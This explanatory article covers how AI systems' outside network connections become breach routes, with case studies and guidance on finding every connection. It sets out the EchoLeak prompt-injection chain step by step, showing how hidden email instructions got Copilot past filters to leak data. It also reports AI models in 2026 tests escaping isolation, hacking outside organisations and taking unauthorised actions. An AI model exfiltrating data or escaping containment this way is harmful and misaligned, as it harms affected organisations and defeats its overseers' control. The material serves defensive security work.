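# Security breaches through AI systems' external network connections, and how isolated facilities guard against them

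## AI systems, their outside connections and what an air gap is

An artificial intelligence (AI) system inside a power plant, a classified office, a hospital or an AI company's laboratory usually has some link to outside networks. The link may bring in a new version of the model or a stream of data, let a vendor's technician log in from another city, or give the system access to the web. Each of these is an external connection, which means any path, permanent or occasional, by which data passes between a system and a network its operator does not control. A memory stick that a contractor carries in twice a year is also an external connection. An attacker can come in through such a path, and information can go out through it. The unauthorised removal of data from a system is called exfiltration.

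Older industrial equipment ran without any connection to external networks, but industrial sites have since connected it to office networks and cloud services for flexibility and lower costs, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. AI can add to these connections, because some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need the internet to function, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight US and foreign partner agencies.

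### The parts of an AI system

An assistant that answers questions about a facility has at least five parts, which differ considerably in what they need from outside.

A large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, is a set of files containing the numbers it learned in training, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. If the files are on the operator's own machine, the model can answer questions without a network connection, because producing an answer is arithmetic on the weights. The operator still has to get the model, and any later replacement, from outside. If a provider runs the model in its cloud, every question leaves the site, along with any documents the assistant attaches. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that GE Vernova, a gas turbine maker, deployed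 at two gas power plants. The assistant could not use a cloud model because plant networks commonly prohibit sending live data to the public internet.

Serving software loads the weights into memory, takes in questions and returns answers. Ollama is a popular program of this kind that people choose to run models on their own machines. But one of its commands downloads model weights from a remote registry (an online store of models) and another uploads weights to one, according to *OllamaDrama* (2026). Ollama can also relay questions to models in the cloud, so a remote computer may answer a question that a user types into the local program.

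The document index lets a general-purpose model answer from a facility's own papers, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the manuals into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model with the question. The index needs new and revised documents from outside, and those can carry indirect prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them. Some indexes need no outside material. For example, Fu and Gabriel built a graph of control signals from a file that the plant's engineering software exports. For a site with seven controllers, the graph has about 221,000 nodes, and a laptop builds it in under 30 seconds.

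Tools are programs that the assistant can run, such as a database query, a web search or a script that opens a work order. Whether they need an outside connection depends on which ones the operator installs. A web search always needs the internet. Fu and Gabriel's assistant has eight fixed operations for looking things up in its graph, and all of them run on site.

The last group is the supporting services an AI system needs to run: name lookup (which turns a web address into a machine's numerical address), logging, authentication, a store of software packages and a clock. They are easy to forget because users never see them. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes a problem with the clock. The test device refused updates that had passed an expiry date, but it had to rely on its own clock to judge the date, because a machine without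 a network cannot check the time against an outside source.

Most of these needs arise when somebody installs or updates the system, and few arise while it answers a question. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis put a model server and a document index on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a credit card, and ran both inside a software compartment with no route to any network. An outbound request from inside the compartment failed, as intended. The system still answered 300 questions in each of five configurations, producing 1,500 responses in about eleven and a half hours.

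### An invented example: the plant assistant

Consider an invented power plant that runs a maintenance assistant on a single server. The server holds a local language model, the software that serves it and an index of the plant's maintenance manuals. Three links lead away from the server:

- a feed from the historian, the database that records the plant's measurements over time;
- a support line, through which the vendor's engineers log in from their own offices when something breaks;
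- an online licence check, in which the software contacts the vendor's server at intervals to confirm that the plant's subscription is still valid.

A technician who asks why a pump is running hot gets an answer that draws on both the manual and last week's readings.

The invented assistant resembles the real GE Vernova system, whose model also runs on one on-premises server and whose links to plant data are read-only. The support line and the licence check are common enough in commercial software that CISA advises plant owners to ask vendors whether their products can work without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud.

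Only the support line and the licence check are strictly external connections, since the plant controls both ends of the historian feed. But the feed determines how much an intruder could reach. CISA uses the Purdue model, a layered map of industrial networks that runs from sensors and motors at Level 0 to business systems at Levels 4 and 5. Historians sit at Level 3, with the systems that supervise the whole site. Language models typically sit at Levels 4 and 5 and may work on data that the plant has exported from lower levels. The hypothetical server connects these layers, so anyone who takes it over through the vendor's support line controls a machine with a live connection to Level 3.

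### Inbound, outbound and two-way links

An inbound link carries data into a facility, an outbound link carries data out, and a two-way link does both. Network engineers also use "inbound" and "outbound" to describe which side opens the connection. The invented plant's licence check is outbound in the engineers' sense because the plant's server opens the connection, but data flows both ways, since the server sends a request and the software acts on the reply.

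Nearly all ordinary internet traffic flows in both directions. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), one of the internet's main protocols, lets two machines "exchange streams of data", in the words of the NIST glossary, and guarantees that the data arrives, which requires the receiver to report back to the sender. So a firewall rule that allows "outbound connections only" still lets data in as well as out. Stouffer and colleagues note that sites vary considerably in how they control outbound traffic from their control networks, and suggest making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones. Egress control is the general name for rules and devices that limit what a system may send out, where to and how fast. A strict version uses an allowlist, which lets through only the destinations, programs or message types it names.

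### What counts as an air gap

NIST takes its definition of an air gap from RFC 4949, an internet standards document. CNSS (2015), the US committee that issues security rules for national security computer systems, includes the same definition in its glossary. Under this definition, two systems have an air gap between them if they are "not connected physically" and "any logical connection is not automated". Data can therefore still cross an air gap, but only if a person deliberately moves it by hand.

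The wording doesn't clearly exclude radio connections. A laptop with a working Wi-Fi card may have no cable attached, so a careless reader could call it air-gapped. In October 2022, a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and issuers of website certificates agree on common rules, discussed a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, worried that this would not be enough, since people might think they had met the condition by switching the radio off in software. Josefowitz expected that nobody could overcome an air gap without physical tampering that leaves evidence, such as a cable where none should be. This demanding test is useful because several arrangements that people call air gaps fail it.

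Logical isolation does not qualify as an air gap, because it relies on software settings or firewalls to separate equipment that remains physically connected. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a hospital language model that 22 radiologists tried out. The hospital's team divided the network into segments, set firewall rules on the host computer and monitored the isolation while the model ran. The deployment passed automated tests that assumed an attacker had already broken in. These are serious measures, but they depend on settings, and a wrong setting can reopen a path without anyone touching a cable. The Raspberry Pi's software compartment has the same limit. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis say that it shows their software needs no network, but that it does not reproduce the dangers a real air gap faces, such as removable media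 and insiders.

The industry uses "air gap" more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists three types, including "logical air gaps", in which encryption and access rights provide the separation within a single network. These are not air gaps under the NIST definition, so a buyer should ask a vendor who uses the term what physically connects the two systems.

Logical isolation usually relies on a firewall, a gateway that restricts traffic between two networks. Its administrator can change its rules at any time, which is convenient but also a weakness. A data diode is much stronger in this respect, because it is hardware that lets data pass between two networks in only one direction, and no change of settings can reverse it. But it is still a physical connection, and data crosses it with no person involved, so it meets neither condition for an air gap. Neither does a cross-domain guard, a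 device that inspects and filters each item passing between networks of different sensitivity.

### Five degrees of connection

Several arrangements fall between a cloud service and an air gap. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis sort them into five "connectivity regimes", from C0 to C4.

| Regime | Link to outside networks | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband link to the cloud | In the cloud, or partly there | Continuously, with the provider in charge |
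| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favours computing on site | On site, with the cloud as a fallback | By frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline and synchronises periodically | Entirely on site | In scheduled windows |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way link | Entirely on site | As signed files over controlled channels or media, including approved one-way links |
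| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection | Entirely on site, with everything installed in advance | By hand, with checks before use |

The scale is the two researchers' own proposal, not a recognized standard. They work for securagen.ai, a company that develops software in this area. They point out that the scale does not measure connection alone, since a C0 site and a C1 site may have identical internet connections and differ only in where the model runs.

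Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's most debatable choice is to put a plant whose only link is a permanent data diode in C3. Many people would put it in the top class, C4, since nothing can travel back along the line. The two researchers hold to the strict definition, under which a C4 system has no physical connection and a person controls every transfer. A diode that points into a facility delivers whatever the sender puts on it, so a bad update can arrive without anyone deciding to bring it in, whereas at C4 somebody has to carry the update in. Even so, the researchers expect the decisive risks at both C3 and C4 to be tampered updates, removable media, insiders and covert channels (hidden ways of signalling out of a machine that has no network).

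One small supporting service can determine where a whole system falls on the scale, and an owner who overlooks it may rate the system too high. The invented plant assistant's model runs entirely on site, which suggests C2 or better. But if the software stops working when the licence check fails, the assistant cannot operate offline and is closer to C1, without a cloud fallback.

### What each kind of facility protects

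How much isolation a facility needs, and in which direction, depends on what it has to lose.

A power plant mainly needs to protect safe operation. CISA uses "safety" to mean physical safety, because OT systems can harm people and property, and it judges that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. The worst case for a plant is a false command or reading from outside. Letting measurements out is usually less dangerous, so plants that install a data diode tend to set it to let data out but not in. Plants also hold sensitive documents. CISA singles out network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents as valuable to attackers for years, and loading them into an AI assistant's index gathers them in one place.

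The main risk at a classified site is a leak of information. Staff often handle the most sensitive material in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building officially accredited for highly classified US material. It makes sense to point a diode inward here, so that the site can receive data from less secret networks but send nothing back. Hospitals have a similar need to protect patient records, but they also have to keep treating patients.

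An AI laboratory has to protect its model weights, which are files typically some gigabytes or more in size. A thief who gets a complete copy out can run the model without anything further from the laboratory. The laboratory also has to protect people outside it. For example, researchers may have a model practise breaking into computers, and they must make sure it can reach only their own. In that case the boundary is there to keep the AI system in, so the engineers who build it have to treat the system itself as a possible attacker.

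## How an outside connection becomes an attack route

An attacker who gets in through an external connection usually has to take several steps before doing serious harm. First, something the attacker controls reaches the entry point, a machine inside the facility. The attacker then has privileges there, such as the right to run programs or read files. Those privileges may give access to a second system, where the worst damage often happens.

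AI can make entry points harder to find. CISA warns that if a vendor is not open about its product, the owner may not know about some of its outside connections.

Small changes to the invented plant assistant and its three links (the historian feed, the support line and the licence check) can create four different attack routes, each with a real counterpart.

### A line that goes around the firewall

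Suppose the plant's firewall refuses nearly all traffic from the internet. The vendor's engineers find this a nuisance, so the vendor installs a separate line from its office to the assistant's server, bypassing the firewall. If malicious software infects the vendor's office, it can travel down the line and take over a program on the server, such as the one that serves the model, gaining that program's privileges. The next system within reach is the historian, and if it fails, the operators lose their record of the plant's measurements.

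Something similar happened on 25 January 2003 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. The case involved no AI, but an AI vendor's support line could fail in the same way. The plant was infected by Slammer, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained the infection in a notice to reactor operators (NRC, 2003). Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft SQL Server 2000, a database program, and ran with the database's privileges. Each infected machine sent 376-byte packets to random addresses, and any vulnerable machine that received one began to do the same. The packets travelled by the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which, unlike TCP, does not need the receiver to reply, so a link that only let data in would have been enough for the worm to enter.

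FirstEnergy Nuclear, which ran the plant, had a corporate firewall that blocked the port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that Slammer used. But a consultant who supplied software to the company had a T1 line, a dedicated data line, that bypassed the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's company, entered the corporate network through that line and spread among the servers there. It then moved to the plant's network, according to a news report archived on the Information Security News mailing list. FirstEnergy put a firewall between the two networks only after the infection.

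The worm created so much traffic that the plant's computers could no longer communicate with each other. It did not steal data or send commands to equipment. The computers began to slow down in the morning. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a screen that shows the plant's most important readings, which stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which stayed down for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

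The consequences were small, partly through luck. The reactor had been offline since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of its vessel. A commission spokesman told CBS News that operators use the two lost systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents. Losing them during an accident at a running plant could have mattered much more. An analogue backup to the display kept working throughout. According to an NRC (2003) press release, neither system affects the safe operation of a plant. The commission's rules required the systems that do affect it to be isolated or to have "send-only communication", as OODA Loop (2003) reported. The worm did not affect the plant's control and protection functions.

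FirstEnergy had two earlier chances to prevent the infection. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July 2002, more than six months before, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. In February 2002, the commission had sent plant owners a security order that warned about external connections that bypass network protections. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done.

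The NRC notice lists both the T1 line and the missing patch as main causes, but the line seems more important. The patch would have stopped Slammer but not a worm that exploited some other flaw. The firewall was already blocking the traffic that Slammer needed, and the commission concluded that the corporate network would have escaped infection if the consultant's line had joined it in front of the firewall. Afterward, FirstEnergy required staff to document every external connection and began filtering data entering the plant network as strictly as data entering the corporate one. CISA now similarly advises that any new path that comes with an AI system, such as remote access, should need approval and go through the plant's existing checkpoints.

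### Stolen credentials for an AI service

Suppose the invented plant reroutes the support line through the firewall and requires the vendor's engineers to log in. The vendor stores a digital key for each customer's assistant in its own cloud so that its engineers can connect quickly when something breaks. An attacker who gets into that cloud can copy every customer's key. A connection made with the plant's key looks like ordinary support work, so the firewall lets it through. The attacker then has the support account's privileges, which may well be an administrator's. The server also holds the password it uses to read the historian, so the attacker can copy months of measurements. The attacker can then search the maintenance documents for passwords to other systems.

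Customers of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, suffered an attack of this kind in August 2025. Many had connected Drift to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of their own customers. Drift accessed those records through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on a user's behalf without knowing the user's password. The program instead presents a token, which is a string of characters. Unless the user sets further limits, a token works for anyone who has a copy.

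The attackers reached the data indirectly. Between March and June 2025 they had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores program code, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems. They then got into Drift's part of Amazon's cloud, where they obtained the customers' tokens.

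Google's threat analysts investigated the thefts, which Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google describe in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025). From about 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which Google's analysts believe was their main purpose. They deleted the records of their search jobs but did not manage to remove the logs. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens.

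Salesloft at first indicated that the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues corrected this on 28 August, reporting that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email link and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google's team then told customers to treat every token Drift held as compromised. When a service that connects to many others is breached, its customers have the difficult task of working out everything they ever connected to it.

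A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). That figure is probably a count of targets, since it includes at least one company that lost nothing. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By September, nearly 40 companies, more than 20 of them security vendors, had said publicly that the attack involved them. In late August, only days after the thefts ended, Google's incident responders said they had not yet seen anyone use the stolen passwords and keys in a further attack.

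The attackers wanted the tokens held by Drift's AI and did not need to trick the AI itself. Any other program with the same access would have served them as well. Testing whether an assistant gives safe answers does not reveal this danger, which depends on what the assistant can access and where its credentials are stored.

CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* describes what happened to two of the targets, both security companies. Okta, which sells login software, had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from an allowlist of network addresses. The attackers had a valid token but tried it from other addresses, so Salesforce rejected it. Zscaler had not restricted the token this way. It had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons, but left the token active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended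 on it. The attackers obtained customers' names, business contact details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler learned of the theft from Salesforce a week after it had ended. Its security chief said that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, so vetting the vendor had not helped.

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls the address limit "the single most important control" in preventing the breach. The limit took considerable work to set up, and many online services do not offer it. Okta also recommends tying a token to the program that requested it, so that a stolen copy does not work elsewhere, though it has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells products that support this method. The address limit has better evidence behind it because it stopped a real attack. It may also have stopped a second attack, which began in late October 2025 and stole Salesforce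 tokens through another business application, Gainsight. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that the company, also a Gainsight customer, avoided a breach that time too.

### Outside text that steers the assistant

An attacker may not need to break into anything if the target's language model reads outside documents. Suppose the invented plant's vendor passes on a service bulletin in which somebody has hidden a paragraph, perhaps in white text on a white page. The plant adds the bulletin to the assistant's index. Weeks later, a technician asks why a pump is running hot. The software retrieves the bulletin along with pages of the manual, and the model receives the hidden paragraph together with the question. The paragraph contains instructions for the model to write last week's readings into the web address of a picture and to show the picture with its answer.

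Suppose also that the plant lets the assistant display pictures from the vendor's website, over the path already open for the licence check. The technician's screen requests the picture, and the request carries the readings out of the plant. The firewall allows this because the request goes to a permitted address. If the vendor's website passes such requests on to other sites, the readings can reach the attacker. The attacker got in through the bulletin and used the assistant's permission to read the historian.

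In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an attack of this kind worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's emails and files. The attack became known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed it from public information, though they did not repeat it themselves. It had four steps, and three of them (the first, third and fourth) got past a defence that Microsoft had put in place:

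1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. Microsoft had a filter to catch emails that contained instructions for Copilot, but this one read like a request to a human colleague, and the filter missed it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, although the email came from a stranger.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts private information into a web address in its answer. Microsoft removed ordinary outside links from answers, but its filter did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
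4. The address belongs to a picture, which the employee's screen loads automatically, and this sends the information out. Microsoft allowed pictures only from an allowlist of sites. One of the permitted sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from elsewhere, so it relayed the request to the attacker's server.

The attacker needed no account at the organisation, because Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. The employee did not have to click on anything. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen a broken picture at most.

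Aim Security reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. The two companies made it public on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. EchoLeak is good evidence that the route can work against a widely used product with several defences, though it provides no evidence of how often criminals use the route.

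Other researchers have found the same weakness before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link. In June 2025, researchers reported ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email could make the feature look for sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the request came from the service's computers, not the user's, so the user's employer might see no trace of it on its network. An organisation that uses a cloud assistant therefore can't rely on its firewall to control what the assistant sends out.

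#### Why three ingredients are dangerous together

EchoLeak required an assistant with access to private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel. Each of these is common and often useful. An assistant that can't read private documents isn't much help with a company's work, and most offices get email from strangers.

A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved documents as a single stretch of text, and it can't reliably tell which sentences are instructions from its user. Older software often avoids this problem by accepting data only in a strict format, so that a name or a number can't be mistaken for a command. Reddy and Gujral point out that this doesn't work for ordinary language, which has no such format. So anyone who can get text into the model's input has some chance of directing it. If the model also has access to private data and an outbound channel, that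 person may be able to make it send the data out.

If one of the three is missing, the theft fails:

- **No private data.** The attacker can still direct the assistant, but the assistant has nothing worth sending.
- **No untrusted input.** The assistant has secrets and a way to send them, but the attacker has no means of telling it to do so.
- **No outbound channel.** The assistant may follow the hidden instructions, but the result stays on the technician's screen.

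The third would be easiest for the invented plant to remove. To be useful, the assistant needs the historian and new manuals and bulletins, but its answers don't need pictures from the internet. The plant would also have to remove the licence check or make sure that the model could not influence what the check sends.

This prevents only theft. A hidden paragraph could still make the assistant give a technician bad advice about a pump, or change records if it had a tool for doing so. The owner also has to remove the ingredient completely. Microsoft had restricted Copilot's outbound channel with an allowlist, but a single permitted site that relayed requests was enough to defeat it.

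Reddy and Gujral list measures that they expect would have stopped the leak, including a strict allowlist of web addresses, tighter rules on which pictures the screen may load, and a person's approval before Copilot uses outside content. They expect that labelling outside text as untrusted would not have been enough alone. They ran no experiments, so these are predictions, and they are not entirely consistent. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in their summary table, they mark a rule that favours internal sources by default as unable to stop the automatic leak. This may be because an employee can override the default by asking Copilot to include outside mail, which brings the attacker's text back in.

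### A connection the AI system uses by itself

An AI system can also cause a breach without an attacker. Suppose the invented assistant gets a new tool that lets it run small scripts on its server. The firewall rule for the licence check should let the server contact only the vendor's website, but it mistakenly allows any website. Nobody notices, because the server has only ever contacted the vendor. One day a technician asks for a manual that is missing from the index. The assistant tries several ways to find it, discovers that it can reach the web, and posts the pump's fault history on a public forum to ask for help. The plant's data is now on an outside computer, and the assistant sent it there using access that the plant had granted.

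Two AI companies disclosed much more serious cases in July 2026. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) and other reports describe how OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment during a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests, through an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew was open.

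The barrier OpenAI had placed on the outside connection failed, while in Anthropic's case there was no barrier. Anthropic learned of its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 earlier test runs. The oldest incident dated from April, so the open connection had gone undetected for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

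These tests are an extreme case. Anthropic wanted to measure what its models could do, so it asked them to break into computers in a fictional exercise and removed the safeguards that its public products carry. A maintenance assistant has no such task and is probably a weaker model. But the operators of an ordinary assistant can also rely on what they believe about a connection without checking it, as Anthropic did when it told its models that they had no internet access.

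In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as a failure of operational security and also as two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Checking connections should be enough if the only fault was an open connection, but if the model may also do harm through any connection it has, then one that someone opened on purpose is dangerous too. A case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August supports the second view. One of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it access.

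Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to run such tests with no internet access by default, to verify this before every test, and to use monitoring that can end a test while it is running. The only outside connection should be to the model itself. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it designed its new controls so that an intruder who takes over one task or one supporting service still can't reach the internet. Supporting services need this attention because many machines share and trust them.

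*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories, goes further and asks organisations to air-gap by default any model capable of cyberattacks, at least at first. The signatories say the incidents can be seen as an irresponsible lapse in standard security practice that stronger isolation and better procedures could have prevented. They do not think isolation is enough, and also call for more work on making models predictable. They accept that some systems will need internet access, and propose an international body to set standards for containing them.

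### Which single cut would have stopped each route

In each of these cases, the intruder used access that already existed. Slammer used the database program's privileges, the Drift attackers used Drift's, and EchoLeak used the employee's. The AI companies' models started from machines that the companies' testers had given them. Most of the connections also had an ordinary purpose, such as supporting a consultant's software or displaying pictures in an answer.

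| Case | Connection | Cut that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | A consultant's line that joined the network behind the firewall | Join the line in front of the firewall |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Drift's link to each customer's Salesforce account | Accept the token only from listed network addresses |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | A permitted web service that relayed picture requests | Block outside pictures, or keep strangers' emails out of Copilot's answers |
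| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Internet access that the testers did not know about | Disconnect the test machines and check before each run |
| OpenAI's test, 2026 | A path out of an environment that was meant to be sealed | Leave no physical connection between the test machines and the internet |

The evidence for these cuts varies. Only the address limit at Okta has stopped the actual attack. The cut for Davis-Besse is the regulator's conclusion after its review, and it is convincing because the firewall was already blocking Slammer's traffic. Nobody has published a test of the EchoLeak cuts against the original attack. For the two laboratory cases, the reasoning is simple because a model can't use a network connection that isn't there, but the cut would also have ruled out any test that needs the internet.

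All five cuts work even if nobody recognises the attack. Okta's setting blocked the stolen token before Okta knew about the theft. Two of Microsoft's defences, by contrast, had to detect a malicious email or a suspicious link, and the researchers got past both by changing the wording or the format. Such filters are still worth having, but an attacker can keep trying new versions until one gets through.

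No cut in the table would have stopped all of the attacks. Moving the consultant's line would not have protected Drift's customers, whose attackers used a permitted route. Okta's address limit would not have helped against EchoLeak, because the request for private data came from Copilot. A complete air gap would have closed all of these network paths, but it would also have made Drift and Copilot unusable, because both run in the cloud. Infected removable media can also still cross an air gap.

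Owners also have to know about a connection before they can cut it. FirstEnergy's plant engineers did not know how their colleagues had responded to the regulator's warning. Zscaler had stopped using Drift but had not revoked the token that gave Drift access to its Salesforce data. Either company could easily have closed the path beforehand.

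## Finding every connection an AI system has

An owner has to look for connections in several ways, because a link may be missing from the drawings or carry no traffic for months. The usual starting point is an asset inventory, which *CISA Offers OT Asset Inventory Guidance* describes as a regularly updated, structured list of an organisation's systems, hardware and software. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the Australian government's cyber security agency, tells operators of critical infrastructure to list the systems that support their equipment as well as the equipment itself. For an AI system, that means listing the clock and the login service along with the model server.

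### The inventory in six steps

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with CISA and other partners, is guidance for operators who may have to disconnect vital systems in a crisis. In one step, the agency asks operators to map every connection to those systems by collecting architecture diagrams, documents about internet gateways, and the settings of firewalls, routers and virtual private networks (VPNs, which are encrypted tunnels across other networks). The settings are better evidence than the diagrams because they determine what traffic can pass. They also reveal permissions that nobody is using. But they cover only what goes through those devices, so a firewall's settings would not show a line that bypasses it, like the consultant's at Davis-Besse.

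**Software dependencies.** Staff list every program the AI system runs and every library (ready-made code) those programs load. They then check the manuals and settings for outside addresses, automatic updates and usage reports. Some vendors supply a software bill of materials, which helps by listing a product's components but doesn't describe what the product does. Someone who reads the entry "Ollama", for example, would not learn that the program can relay questions to models in the cloud.

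Live traffic can be recorded to find connections, since many network switches can copy everything that passes through them to a recording machine. Encryption usually hides a message's contents but not its destination. The recording should cover at least one restart, one software update and one vendor support session, because many programs contact the outside only at such moments. A month of recording will probably miss a licence that renews once a year. It will also miss any link that does not pass through the switch and any open path that nobody has used yet.

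In **a physical inspection**, someone follows each cable from the server to its other end and opens cabinets to look for modems, antennas and SIM cards. They also check inside the machines for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth cards. A radio scanner can find a transmitter only while it is on, so it will probably miss one that turns on briefly once a day. Phone bills may show a forgotten SIM card that the company still pays for. The inspection will not find a remote-access program that uses a known cable.

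An owner of an AI system should ask its vendors which addresses the product contacts, what stops working if the firewall blocks them, who can log in from outside, and whether any of the equipment contains a modem. After attacks on water utilities in July 2026, WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* advised utilities to contact the integrators, service providers and other vendors behind their critical systems, because one supplier may have given many customers the same weak setup. Vendors may not know what their own suppliers' components do, and a good answer proves little by itself, since Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire.

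Staff then reconcile the lists by putting every link in one table and marking which of the five earlier steps found it. Someone has to explain any undocumented link, meaning one that appears in the traffic but not in the design. If a link in the design doesn't appear in the traffic, it may be rarely used, or it may be a leftover that the owner can close. Reconciling the lists can't reveal a link that all five steps missed. The table also starts to go out of date with the next software update, so the owner has to repeat the checks after installation.

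Reviewing paperwork before making physical checks has a precedent in the nuclear industry. With input from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a self-assessment method for nuclear plants. Staff identify the plant's critical digital equipment, review it on paper, and then run tests to check the review.

### Cellular modems at water utilities

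On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit control equipment at more than 30 community water utilities in Minnesota, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). Most confirmed cases involved remote monitoring and control technology, including programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. In Braham, workers noticed a malfunction in the well supplying the water tower. They isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, as the mayor confirmed in CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. In Plymouth, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations and disconnected them from the cellular network, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

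CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that even water organisations with mature security should check their external connections, because operators, vendors or integrators may have installed undocumented cellular modems that routine scans miss. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes a later CISA statement that attackers had targeted more than 100 systems across the US water sector, "commonly via programmable logic controllers (PLCs) connected directly to a cellular modem". These controllers were not AI systems, but a vendor could fit the same kind of modem to an AI server.

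Minnesota did not release technical details for each utility during its investigation, so the national pattern doesn't establish how many of the state's 30 or more systems the attackers reached through modems. The state cautioned that "impacted" meant investigators had found malicious activity, not that a community had lost its water, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. At some utilities elsewhere, incidents reported to the FBI caused flooding and loss of water pressure, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026).

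In August, CISA published instructions for finding such equipment from the outside. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) explains that owners can look up their own network addresses in Shodan or Censys, which are search engines for internet-connected devices, or use CISA's scanning service. Owners should quickly investigate any open industrial port, though it does not prove that anyone has broken in. A search of the company's addresses can miss cellular modems, which often get their addresses from the mobile carrier, so someone still has to open the cabinet and look for them.

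### Other links that owners overlook

Name lookup is easy to miss because every program uses it and people rarely think of it as an external connection. A local lookup server usually forwards queries it can't answer to outside servers, so it can give machines a way out even when they have no other. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that on 20 September a model reached the web through a misconfigured lookup server. OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks.

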